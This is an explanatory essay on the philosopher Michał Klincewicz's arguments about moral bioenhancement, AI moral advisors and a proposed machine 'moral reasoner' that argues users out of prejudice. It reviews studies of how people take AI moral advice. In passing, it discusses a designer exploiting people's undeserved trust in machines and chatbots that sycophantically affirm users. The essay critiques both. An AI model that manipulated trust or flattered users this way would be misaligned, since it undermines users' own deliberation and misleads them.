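# Michał Klincewicz on AI Moral Advisors and Moral Enhancement

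## Why improve morality with drugs, and where does Klincewicz disagree?

Michał Klincewicz is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who studies, among other things, whether technology can make people morally better. His CV (Klincewicz, 2025) lists degrees in computer science and philosophy, a 2013 doctorate from the City University of New York on time and conscious experience, and assistant professorships at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. His research includes AI-generated propaganda, choice in video games, and the prospect of AI systems acting as moral advisors, according to his European Commission profile (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *Michal Klincewicz*).

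That last interest is part of a wider debate about moral enhancement, which is any deliberate intervention to make people morally better in motive, judgement or conduct. Parents, priests and novelists have long attempted this, but philosophers disagree about moral bioenhancement, which uses biomedical means such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. Forsberg and Douglas, in *Moral enhancement*, give as examples drugs that might diminish aggression, suppress implicit racial bias or amplify empathy. Many critics of such drugs appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their life by their own choices and reasons.

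### The argument from danger

The best-known case for moral bioenhancement comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who published it as an article in 2008 and expanded it into a book four years later. They start from the claim that harming people is much easier than benefiting them to the same extent. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any will ever get the chance to save as many. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that this is because staying alive requires countless conditions to hold at once. Someone who removes one of these conditions takes away all the good that the person's life would still have contained, whereas a rescuer secures only one of them and can claim only part of the credit for the good that follows.

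In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris finds the asymmetry absurd. He points to the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a 2009 flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard, and to vaccines, which save millions. Persson and Savulescu reply that a rescuer, unlike a killer, has to wait for a threat. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year World Health Organization campaign that had to reach every country, and it required medical research that spreading a disease does not. Harris's examples show that great benefits are possible, which nobody had denied, but not that they are as easy to bring about as great harms.

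Technology increases the harm people can do. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states acquired the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century perhaps millions of people will acquire comparable power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. If even a tiny fraction of a huge population wants to cause harm on that scale, somebody will be able to do it. Persson and Savulescu call the worst case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever.

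Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue in *Unfit for the Future* that human moral psychology lags behind technologies whose effects reach across the world and far into the future. On their account, people lived for most of the species' history in groups small enough that everyone knew each other, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings and the immediate future. Natural selection fitted moral feeling to those conditions. People have a sense of justice, but it largely extends only to their in-group. In the chapter *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, they consider wars over shrinking supplies of oil, land and water, but they treat collapse as avoidable because humans are unusually good at learning from experience.

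There are two different dangers here, the malice of a few people and the indifference of nearly everyone. A treatment for indifference could do some good even if only a third of the population took it, but a treatment for malice fails if it misses a single determined person, who is also the least likely to volunteer. The 2008 article, as Harris quotes it, therefore held that a safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. That raises the question of who would run the programme. As the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) points out, people who write the rules before they are treated will write their own moral defects into them, and treating people before there are any rules seems hasty.

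Persson and Savulescu agree that education can weaken racism, but they argue that being good takes more than knowing what is good. It also takes a motive strong enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism and fear of strangers, and they think teaching does little to strengthen motives. They suggest that this is why morality has improved so little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates compared with technology. They regard altruism and the sense of justice as the core moral dispositions. Both seem to them to have a biological basis, because identical twins resemble each other in both and because women on average show more empathy than men. They infer that biomedical means ought to be able to strengthen these dispositions.

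This step is the weakest, because resemblance between twins suggests that genes contribute to a trait but doesn't show which substance would change the trait, or whether the change would leave the rest of the person's character intact. Persson and Savulescu concede that finding a working treatment may take "quite possibly too much time". They therefore argue for research, saying the danger is grave enough that people should look for every means of moral improvement, including biomedical ones.

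### The freedom to fall

In his best-known objection, Harris quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris locates freedom in the gap between knowing the good and doing it. If drugs closed that gap, he argues, good conduct would no longer be a choice, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with prior causes fully determining what people do, then a treatment that makes people act on their moral judgement more often only changes which causes are at work, and leaves them as free as before. If freedom instead requires some indeterminacy, that indeterminacy will prevent any treatment from being fully effective. Either way, they say, the treated person resembles someone who is already virtuous, who cannot bring themselves to do certain things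 and whom nobody considers unfree for that reason.

Thomas Douglas, another defender of biomedical methods, makes a simpler point in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. Milton's line is plainly false if it means that people already behave well enough. If it means only that they can behave well, it is no objection to helping them do so, especially as Harris admits how often people give in to temptation.

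The argument then moved to thought experiments. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) imagine a "freaky mechanism" in someone's brain that would force the right decision if the person were about to make a wrong one. The person makes the right decision unaided, so the mechanism never fires. The person could not have decided otherwise, yet seems to deserve full praise, because they decided for ordinary reasons.

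Their God Machine extends the idea to a whole society. A computer monitors every human mind. When it detects that someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, it changes that person's mind within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion, because Savulescu and Persson think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes a passage in which any loss of freedom "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims".

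Harris compares life under the machine to selling oneself into slavery and asks who would hold it to account. Persson and Savulescu suggest regular review by an elected assembly, but add that the machine should stop the assembly from ever voting to permit torture. The machine would then control the body that reviews it, which supports Harris's point about accountability. Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, adds that the machine makes people unfree even when it is idle, because they live at the mercy of its judgement. Harris (2016) asks in *Moral Blindness* whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose to try to be good.

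The God Machine, though, settles less of the dispute about drugs than the heated debate around it suggests. Persson and Savulescu say that the freaky mechanism is not a moral enhancement, because it leaves the person's motives unchanged. Jonathan Pugh similarly observes in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that someone who has lost only the freedom to act may keep every immoral motive. The thought experiment supports the view that preventing atrocities is worth some loss of freedom, but a pill that increased sympathy would need a separate defence.

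Harris has two further objections that do not draw on Milton. One is that holding back cognitive enhancement, meaning improvements to memory, alertness or reasoning, would slow science and so lead to more deaths. He read the 2008 article as a call to do this until moral enhancement was ready. Gordon and Ragonese add in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that slower science would delay moral enhancement itself. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever asked for a halt and want both kinds of research to proceed at once.

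The other objection bears more directly on Klincewicz. Harris argues that racial prejudice, unlike a fear of spiders, rests on beliefs about groups of people. Those beliefs are often false, and the obvious remedy for a false belief is evidence and argument. Persson and Savulescu answer that xenophobic reactions persist after people learn that racism is false. Both claims can be true, of different people or of the same person at different times, and a drug could at most help with the xenophobic feeling.

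### What the drugs can do

*Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), a handbook chapter by Brian Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, surveys candidate drugs as well as electrical and magnetic stimulation of the brain. Oxytocin, a hormone, might increase trust and generosity. Drugs that alter serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, might reduce aggression and the willingness to harm. Experimenters have shifted people's judgements about fairness and harm by disrupting activity in particular brain regions, but in contrived settings, and it is unclear how the results apply to ordinary life. According to the chapter, the results closest to real life come from medicine. Doctors have used methylphenidate, a stimulant, to reduce aggression in violent offenders with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and other drugs to lower the sexual desire of convicted sex offenders. Critics question whether this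 is moral enhancement or only control of behaviour.

The chapter gives little reason to think that simply increasing a moral emotion would improve people, which is striking given that Savulescu co-wrote it. Counsellors and nurses who feel too much empathy burn out, and people give more readily to one identifiable child than to a larger number of anonymous patients whom the same money would help more. A dose of oxytocin may therefore improve one person's conduct and worsen another's, depending on their values, their state of mind and the decision in front of them. On this view, a good person can control empathy, recognising when it should guide action and feeling it or holding it back accordingly. No drug in the survey has been shown to supply that control. Sparrow objects more bluntly that if a warm feeling towards others counts as moral improvement, then alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana already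 provide it.

### Klincewicz's diagnosis and his doubts

Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, accepts most of the diagnosis. People care for those closest to them and ignore large anonymous groups. They can be moved by the suffering of someone nearby yet apathetic about far greater suffering. Technology also now raises moral questions for which their inherited psychology did not prepare them. He calls these problems together the Moral Lag Problem, which he defines as everything that causes people to be less moral than they could or should be. He attributes the prediction of global catastrophe to Persson and Savulescu and does not argue for it himself.

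Klincewicz defines the problem more broadly than Persson and Savulescu do. He includes bad upbringing, citing Aristotle's view that only people already raised well can profit from studying ethics. He also includes rationalisation, the habit of finding respectable reasons for what one wanted to do anyway. No single remedy, including his own, could solve a problem that covers every cause of bad conduct. But his broader definition also exposes a gap in the biomedical programme. Persson and Savulescu write mainly about people who know what is right but lack the will to do it. Someone who has reasoned their way to the wrong conclusion has a different problem, and more willpower might make them behave worse.

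Klincewicz distinguishes between ways of improving morality that change the environment and ways that change the person. The first group includes street lighting that makes people less aggressive and restaurant advertising that tells customers whether the food is fair trade. In the second he lists serotonin drugs, the stimulant modafinil, oxytocin, intervention in the brain, genetic manipulation and moral education. In 2016 he offers little argument against the drugs, but presents his own proposal, a program that uses ethical theories to argue with its users, as a promising alternative. The fuller case against relying on drugs came in 2018.

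### Training instead of treatment

Klincewicz wrote *Drugs and Hugs* (2018) with the philosopher Lily Frank and with Marta Sokólska, whose master's thesis in cognitive science supplied part of the material. The paper challenges an assumption that advocates of biomedical methods often leave undefended, that moral education is inadequate. The three authors agree that education based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, in which people develop morally by advancing through stages of reasoning, is inadequate. But they argue that psychology has moved on since Kohlberg and that moral education can change with it.

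Their main premise is that the mind contains no special moral faculty. Moral thinking is one thing only in the sense that its many parts together do one job, and each part is connected to other processes of thought and feeling. A drug that acts on one mechanism will therefore also affect whatever else that mechanism does, and it will do little for a person whose moral failings have another source.

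They replace the faculty with dispositions, which they understand through the cognitive-affective personality system, a theory published by the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda in 1995. Earlier philosophers had looked at experiments in which small changes of situation altered how people behaved, and concluded that stable character traits may not exist. Mischel and Shoda looked for stability in "if… then…" patterns. For example, a man may be patient if a stranger asks him for help and short-tempered if his brother does. He seems inconsistent if we expect him to be equally kind to everyone, but the pattern may hold for years. It is produced by his thoughts and feelings, interacting with his mood and the people he is with, so a change in how he interprets his brother's requests could change what he does.

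The "hugs" that Klincewicz, Frank and Sokólska propose are activities that exercise the relevant thoughts and feelings indirectly. One is reading. They draw on work with reading groups in prisons and on a 2013 experiment by Kidd and Castano in *Science*, which reported that literary fiction improves theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Another is theatre, including courses that use acting to teach empathy to medical students and the forum theatre of the Brazilian director Augusto Boal, in which audience members step into a scene and try to change how it goes. A third is caring for animals, from classroom pets to programmes in Colorado and Arizona in which prisoners work with wild horses.

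The authors say that such techniques promise results similar to those of direct interventions, with fewer risks. The claim about risk is easy to believe, but "similar results" is a modest promise when the drugs have achieved so little. Some of the evidence also measures the ability to tell what other people think and feel, which a swindler needs too, rather than morality. The warning about empathy in *Moral Neuroenhancement* applies to novels as much as to nasal sprays, because a reader who gains empathy may still direct it at the wrong people. The "if… then…" picture does help here, since it makes the target of training a response to a particular kind of situation rather than a general increase in warmth.

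Philosophers dispute whether the underlying theory can support this approach, and *Drugs and Hugs* cites both critics and defenders of its value for understanding character. One difficulty is that a cruel person's "if… then…" patterns are as stable as a kind person's. The theory can describe how a disposition works and where it might fail, but somebody still has to decide which dispositions are worth having. Another difficulty is speed, which was Persson and Savulescu's original complaint against education. Prison programmes that use horses can take only a limited number of people. Software might reach large numbers. Klincewicz had already named it as a method, and in 2019 he combined it with the idea of training in a proposal for robots that nudge their users towards Stoic exercises.

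## Can an AI advisor improve people by their own values?

Savulescu has also looked for moral enhancement outside medicine. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed a "moral AI", a program that would monitor for conditions that distort moral decisions, make people aware of their biases and advise them on what to do. The advice would follow from each user's own values, which a pill cannot be adjusted to match. Basing the advice on those values was partly a response to the common complaint that people cannot agree on what right action is, and so cannot agree on what to enhance.

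### Scoring an action

Klincewicz describes the moral AI as having four parts. A monitor supplies morally relevant information about the user's surroundings, a prompter alerts users to morally important situations, an adviser nudges them towards a course of action, and an observer tracks what they do. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) describe the monitor as tracking whatever makes the user reason better or worse, such as stress, lack of sleep and hormone levels, so that a tired person could put off a decision. The prompter can also ask users a set of questions, such as whether an act would cross a line they had promised not to cross. None of this requires a machine with moral understanding. Savulescu and Maslen have in mind "weak" AI, ordinary software that gathers and processes data while a human makes the decision.

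Users first give each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1. Savulescu and Maslen suggest nine values: the autonomy of others, benevolence, non-malevolence (not harming others), justice, legality, environmental protection, family and other close relationships, keeping commitments, and maximising net utility (the surplus of good effects over bad). The adviser then estimates how far each available action would uphold or compromise each value, from 1 (fully upholds it) to -1 (fully compromises it). It adjusts these scores by the weights and recommends the action that scores best.

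Suppose an employee learns that her firm's discharge is killing a river, although the firm has a permit for it. She can leak confidential records, which is illegal, or stay silent. The weights below come from Savulescu and Maslen's illustration. The case and the scores are invented, as is the assumption that the program multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

| Value | Her weight | Leak the records | Stay silent |
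|---|---|---|---|
| Non-malevolence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Legality | 0.5 | -1 | 1 |
| Environmental protection | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0** | **0.7** |

The program advises silence. If she raises the weight of environmental protection from 0 to 1, leaking scores 1.0 and silence scores -0.3, so it advises leaking instead, even though conditions at the river are the same.

The employee sets the weights, but whoever builds the program sets the scores, and so has to decide how much harm silence does and to whom. If the program simply adds up the weighted scores, users also can't enter a number that expresses an absolute prohibition. An action that completely betrays a value with the maximum weight loses one point, and upholding some other value can make up for that loss.

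The program would also adjust the weights to fit what users do, so if someone acts in a way that puts legality ahead of justice, it would give legality more weight. This is sensible if the person has changed their mind, but harmful if they have acted against values they still hold. If an employee cares about the river but stays silent out of fear, the program would give too little weight to her concern for rivers.

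### The case of John

Klincewicz objects that every part of this system depends on its user's values, which may rest on prejudice. For example, the prompter might remind people to disregard gender where fairness is at stake. Klincewicz argues that this reminder is useless to someone who doesn't care about gender bias and adds little for someone who does. The adviser might warn a user that lack of sleep is pushing him towards utilitarian choices, those that maximise overall benefit, and away from his more lasting principles. But those principles may be wrong and the utilitarian choice right.

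The argument about reminders overlooks people who care about bias but fail to notice their own. Reminders could help them, much as a spellchecker helps people who care about spelling. Klincewicz has a better argument in the case of John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. John grew up among racist parents, friends and neighbours. Klincewicz accepts that the moral AI might change John's behaviour if his bias were unconscious, but he supposes that John knows his reasons and stands by them.

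The monitor tells John that the victim is Chinese and that this is morally relevant. John agrees but takes this as a reason to leave the officer alone. The prompter points out that the officer is breaking the law, and John finds an excuse for him. Klincewicz recalls that in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, police officers told a lynch mob that lynching was against the law, but the mob went ahead.

Klincewicz then lets John give justice and benevolence the maximum weight, so the adviser may well tell him to report the officer. John still does nothing. He considers himself just, but he thinks Chinese people are so different that justice does not fully apply to them, which Klincewicz calls "othering". If the program changed his weights because he did nothing, he would protest. Klincewicz expects the same of people who grew up answering every challenge by fighting. If a device tells such a person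 that he is getting angry, he is more likely to prepare for a fight than to reflect.

Klincewicz concludes that the moral AI cannot play a normative role, because it has no influence over users when the right action conflicts with what they value. He thinks it could not achieve even modest moral enhancement, let alone overcome the Moral Lag Problem.

Savulescu and Maslen can reply by appealing to moral pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values and that no single ethical theory captures them all. Pluralism differs from relativism, which Klincewicz rejects because it would allow any value, however abhorrent, to count as moral. A pluralist can let one user put family first and another put justice first but still rule out racial hatred, and Savulescu and Maslen say that common morality requires "some objective standards". They add that the moral AI would strengthen autonomy, since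 users would have to think about which principles they endorse and would then follow them more successfully. Klincewicz accepts that a pluralist position avoids relativism, but he argues that the AI would still not improve someone like John, who picked justice and benevolence from Savulescu and Maslen's own list.

That answer is sound, but it shows that the example doesn't quite support Klincewicz's diagnosis. He blames the moral AI's dependence on its user's values, yet the advice John receives is correct. It fails because John ignores it, and he could just as easily ignore a program with the right values built in. Nothing challenges the belief that lets him make an exception of Chinese people. Klincewicz's remedy is a program that argues with its users, which he calls a moral reasoner.

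### The artificial moral advisor

After Klincewicz's paper, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed a fuller design for value-based advice in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start from everyday cases where people fail to act on their values. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where a particular bin's contents go. A shopper who wants free-range eggs has little time to choose and may go by the picture on the box. Their artificial moral advisor (AMA) would look up the facts, apply moral criteria supplied by the user, and recommend the option that fits them best, perhaps with a ranking of the others.

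Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on a theory that the philosopher Roderick Firth published in 1952. Roughly, Firth held that calling something right means saying that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal person. Critics objected that no human being fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer.

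Like Firth's observer, the AMA is consistent and unemotional, and it is impartial unless the user instructs otherwise. It is not omniscient, because a working program has to select which facts to look up. The user's values determine the selection, so a person who cares about animals will get information about farms, and one who cares about wages will get information about employers. The program is not a normal person, but Giubilini and Savulescu say that the human and the program together are normal in every respect that the human has not handed over to the program. The largest departure is that Firth's observer was absolute, whereas the AMA's advice about what the user ought to do is always conditional on the user's principles.

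Few people could state their principles on request, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest several ways to set the AMA's criteria. The AMA could ask users what they think is appropriate in various situations and work out rules from their answers. It could also let users choose from a list of criteria each time, for example by asking someone looking for a restaurant whether animal welfare or fair trade matters to them. Or users could choose a ready-made version. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure what that requires could choose a Catholic AMA that a Catholic expert helped program.

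Giubilini and Savulescu claim that an artificial moral advisor (AMA) would enhance autonomy as well as respect it. People direct their own lives less well when ignorance or haste leads them to act against their own principles, and the AMA would remove some of the ignorance while leaving them free to reject its advice. This is convincing for everyday choices, such as those about eggs and paper cups. It is less convincing for failures of motive, which Savulescu's earlier work with Persson treated as the deeper problem. Giubilini and Savulescu grant that emotions link judgment to action. They suggest connecting the AMA to sensors, citing a study that linked low blood glucose to aggression in married couples. A program with access to someone's glucose level could advise them to postpone an argument.

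The AMA does not accept every value. Giubilini and Savulescu want a panel of moral experts to install "moral filters" so that the program would never advise, for example, killing or stealing. They admit that both are occasionally justified, but think such cases are too rare to matter much. They call ethical relativism indefensible and describe the AMA's relative advice as a first step away from it. They hope the program might one day even become a "persuader", which would bring it close to what Klincewicz wanted.

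Klincewicz's 2016 paper criticizes only Savulescu and Maslen. *Philosophy and Technology* accepted Giubilini and Savulescu's paper in March 2016, published it in December 2017, and included it in an issue the following year. Neither paper cites the other, so applying the case of John to the AMA is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A filter against killing and stealing would not affect a man who merely fails to report something, and a stricter filter against racial discrimination would only give him more advice, which he would ignore.

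Klincewicz has come closest to drawing this inference himself in his 2022 chapter with O'Neill and Kemmer, which discusses AI ethics assistants in general. The chapter distinguishes aligning people's decisions with their core values from making those decisions morally better. Alignment may morally improve the decisions of someone whose core values are roughly right, but it may make things worse if those values are "completely misguided". To improve that person's decisions, an assistant would have to influence the values themselves.

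### Users who want to improve

John is an odd test case for these programs because he has no wish to change, so it is hard to see why he would install one. Savulescu and Maslen promised help with only "some" of people's limitations. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the AMA's help with reflection would not make people more moral unless they had at least a basic commitment to being moral, which they think many people lack. They have in mind users such as committed egalitarians whose racist intuitions still distort their judgement. Klincewicz's own remark about unconscious bias implies that value-based advice might help these users, so he goes too far in denying the moral AI even a modest effect. His objection is fair if the aim is to correct the moral failings of whole societies, because people with the worst values would receive advice that either reflects their values or doesn't influence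 them. The 2022 chapter he co-wrote covers only people who want to improve by their own values.

Even willing users may revise their principles instead of following them. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a utilitarian whose AMA keeps telling him to give half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third, or switch to a milder utilitarianism that requires helping only when it is not too costly. They count this as a strength of the AMA because it moves the user towards reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted principles and particular judgements until they fit together. O'Neill and colleagues cite the same example as a danger, since people may lower their standards if a program confronts them with their inconsistencies too often. The man may have discovered that his theory was too demanding, or he may want to keep the money, and the AMA would record his new principle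 in both cases.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, draw on moral psychology to argue that the AMA's design rests on a mistaken assumption about even well-meaning users, namely that they have a stable set of values they can enter and then live by. But people's moral judgements shift with the wording of a problem, and a single experience, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can change what they care about. Liu and colleagues infer that no one is ever free enough of bias to enter their "true" values. They think Savulescu and Maslen's weights are somewhat more realistic, because people do hold competing values, but still too static. They also doubt that the AMA serves autonomy, because a user would be taking orders from an expert who had only a "transient and noisy snapshot" of their values.

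This argument proves less than Liu and colleagues suggest. People often make rules when they are calm to guide them when they are not, and a shopper who decides on Sunday to avoid factory-farmed meat may be glad of a reminder on Friday. Liu and colleagues reply that the variation is useful because it helps people adapt to new situations. Some of it surely is, but a person can still regret a judgement made in anger, and an advisor could use that regret as a guide.

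Their second argument, which is harder to answer, is that deciding whether to take the AMA's advice is itself a moral judgement, open to the same biases the AMA is supposed to correct. Liu and colleagues cite a large body of research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept information that suits one's outlook and attack information that does not. They also cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's verdict when it agreed with their existing moral and political intuitions. They expect users to follow the advice they like and reject the rest, which would reduce the AMA to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". A version that learned from these choices could gradually stop giving unwelcome advice. How far this would go is unknown, because nobody in these studies used an AMA over months, but the findings suggest that ordinary, well-meaning users would treat some of its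 advice as John treats all of it. Liu and colleagues see more promise in a narrower advisor for doctors, who already share a framework of four principles, though they expect doctors to be biased about its advice too.

In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) notes that people now often ask chatbots for moral guidance, mostly quietly, although nobody designed the chatbots for that purpose. Richter warns of sycophantic systems that mainly affirm what users already think, whereas a good friend or teacher sometimes disapproves.

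Giubilini and Savulescu have since accepted the point about static values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), which they wrote with Porsdam Mann and others, cites Liu and colleagues and says that earlier proposals, including the AMA, wrongly treated personal morality as fixed. It proposes iSAGE, a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) trained on a person's own writings, conversations and perhaps behaviour, which would infer that person's values and follow them as they change. The paper leaves open whether this would work. iSAGE might show an environmentalist who keeps flying home to see family which of the two commitments has mattered more in practice. But the better such a model fits its user's record, the more of the user's faults it will absorb. Trained on John's conversations, iSAGE could learn both that he values justice and that he leaves certain people out of it.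 Users would also choose the training material themselves.

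## Can a machine persuade people to act better without violating their autonomy?

Klincewicz's alternative comes from machine ethics, which tries to build programs that can reason morally. Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI works out what its user's values imply, whereas the moral reasoner Klincewicz proposes would tell users what they ought to do in a particular situation and give reasons that might persuade a rational person. For example, it could answer yes or no when someone asks whether to report an incident. He thinks these abilities would let it play the normative role that the moral AI could not.

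### An argument John has to answer

John kept quiet after seeing a police officer abuse a Chinese person. The reasoner would advise him to report the officer or, if he is willing to do more than the minimum, to tell the officer to stop. Klincewicz expects John to ignore this advice. The program would then argue from uncontroversial premises that silence is immoral. It could draw on Kant's ethics, utilitarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice as fairness. It might use the theory closest to John's outlook, or all of them at once.

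A utilitarian version might start from the premise that everyone's suffering matters equally. The victim suffered, others probably will too if nobody reports the officer, and reporting would be only a small burden for John. John therefore ought to report the officer. He can hardly dispute the facts, so he must either reject the first premise or accept the conclusion.

According to Klincewicz, racist ideology is arguably incompatible with all of these theories. If John cares about morality and is reason-responsive, meaning that good reasons can change what he believes or does, he has to face the contradiction. He can act on the argument, knowingly reject it in favour of his racism, or hold both views while aware that they conflict. But Klincewicz argues that he can't explain the problem away by "othering" the victim.

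That last claim is too strong, because othering is one way to get round the first premise. John can agree that everyone matters equally but add that Chinese people are not part of "everyone" in the relevant sense. He can still do this when given the argument, but he has to state the exception, at least to himself. With the moral AI, he could go on calling himself just without ever stating it. Once he has stated it, he can ask himself what justifies it, and the program can prompt him for a justification.

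Klincewicz thinks John will probably keep his racist beliefs or resign himself to the contradiction, and he doubts that the reasoner would change groups bent on harm, such as the Duluth lynch mob. But John would at least be aware of the conflict, which gives him a real opportunity to change his mind. There is also a chance, "however small", that he will trust the program more than his own racist beliefs, a possibility Klincewicz finds especially promising.

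### Do people trust machines more?

Klincewicz's optimism draws on automation research showing that people can come to trust computers much as they trust each other, and sometimes rely on automated systems when they shouldn't. He suggests that trust between people involves emotions and social judgements, which are open to bias, whereas confidence in a machine often depends on non-social factors such as its past performance. John might dismiss a colleague's argument because he dislikes the colleague, but he has no personal history with a program. A well-designed reasoner could therefore exploit the "sometimes undeserving trust" that people put in technology, and John might listen to an argument he would reject from a person.

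Researchers have since used language models to test parts of this. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the model did better on almost every measure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In a separate study, 501 American adults rated an older model's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants.

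These results support Klincewicz's assumption that people can take a machine's moral arguments seriously. But the raters only judged the advice and didn't have to change their minds or act on it. A Scientific American article on a similar comparison quotes a warning that the model had learned "to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". A good imitation may persuade as well as the original, but it is weak evidence that the model could handle a problem no columnist has written about.

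Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?*, used four studies to measure whether advice changed people's decisions. The first used nine sacrificial dilemmas, in which people must decide whether to harm someone to save others. Advice to respect a moral rule reliably made participants more likely to do so, but utilitarian advice had little effect. In the second study, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and egoistic advice changed decisions. In the third, participants received advice from an AI and a human at once, and when the two disagreed, they based their decisions on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. In the fourth, participants made a decision before receiving any advice, and advice against that decision made them considerably less likely to stick to it. AI and human advice had comparable influence throughout.

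The fourth study is the most encouraging for Klincewicz, because John has already made up his mind too. The third also supports him in part, since participants were more likely to take the human's advice if they saw that person as similar to themselves, and he hoped a machine could avoid this sort of social bias. But his argument depends on machines succeeding where people fail, and on average machines did no better than people. The weak effect of utilitarian advice is also a problem for a program that would sometimes argue from utilitarianism.

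Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, looked more closely at the role of trust. In their first experiment, 189 people in Britain considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 as promised or to a stranger for $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable, yet the label made no significant difference to their answers.

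In the second experiment, 490 people first asked questions of a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. One useless reply recommended daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates were not doing their share of the work. Participants rated the useless chatbot much less trustworthy, but when both chatbots later gave the same sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, the advice influenced people about as much from either one. This counts against the mechanism Klincewicz had in mind, in which a machine's good record gives people the confidence to listen to it. If people follow advice from a source they say they distrust, designers gain little by making the source seem trustworthy.

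### Coercion and persuasion

Even if the reasoner worked, it might be objectionable as paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Klincewicz borrows a contrast from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. A seat belt law interferes very little with driving, but a ban on mountain climbing could take away something central to a climber's sense of who they are. Beliefs can be central in the same way, and Klincewicz says racist beliefs sometimes are. A program that tried to remove them would interfere with how John sees himself, and defenders of the "freedom to fall" would say he must be free to keep them.

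Klincewicz replies that coercion takes away people's say in who they become, while persuasion leaves the decision to them. He acknowledges that Plato, Hobbes and Kant distrusted rhetoric, but he sides with a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. Aristotle agreed that speakers can use rhetoric to exploit people, yet he thought it the best way to reach those whom scientific argument doesn't persuade.

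Klincewicz uses an account by the philosopher George Tsai to separate good persuasion from bad. Rational manipulation means giving someone reasons in a way designed to impede their deliberation. A manipulator might play on a person's neuroses, bury them in relevant information, or deliberately present only some of the evidence. Tsai adds that even honest rational persuasion can infringe autonomy if it expresses a negative attitude towards the listener or takes away their chance to think the matter through. Klincewicz answers that the reasoner has no more attitudes than a thermostat does, and that it prompts people to deliberate when they otherwise might not. In a note he adds that people would have to decide to use it, which implies at least tacit consent to its advice.

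The comparison with a thermostat leaves out the designers, who do have attitudes and would have decided in advance that users like John are wrong and need correcting. If a person can insult someone by pressing arguments on them when they could have worked things out alone, delivering those arguments through a machine may not remove the insult.

The appeal to consent is also incomplete, because someone can agree to hear a program's arguments without agreeing to a design that makes the program seem more reliable than it is. In Klincewicz's example, John is "hooked up" to the system, and Klincewicz does not mention whether John chose this.

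The larger difficulty is that Klincewicz's reply about autonomy is in tension with his argument about trust. Trust could help harmlessly if it only made John willing to read to the end, because nobody he dislikes is speaking, and left him to judge the reasons for himself. But it could also lead him to accept the conclusion because a machine had produced it, regardless of the reasons. Klincewicz's defence of autonomy requires trust to work in the first way. His proposal to exploit undeserved trust fits the second better, since trust that a program hasn't earned gives John no good reason to believe it. A designer who set out to produce such trust would be short-circuiting deliberation, which is what Klincewicz says rational manipulation does.

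The third experiment by Landes and colleagues suggests that people more often defer to advice than are persuaded by the reasons for it. They advised 663 people to take the selfish option and gave plausible reasons, absurd reasons (such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated), or no reasons, only a summary of the dilemma. Advice with plausible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that participants checked the advice for obvious nonsense and then deferred to it. They note that Krügel and others independently found that adding a justification made no difference in a sacrificial dilemma.

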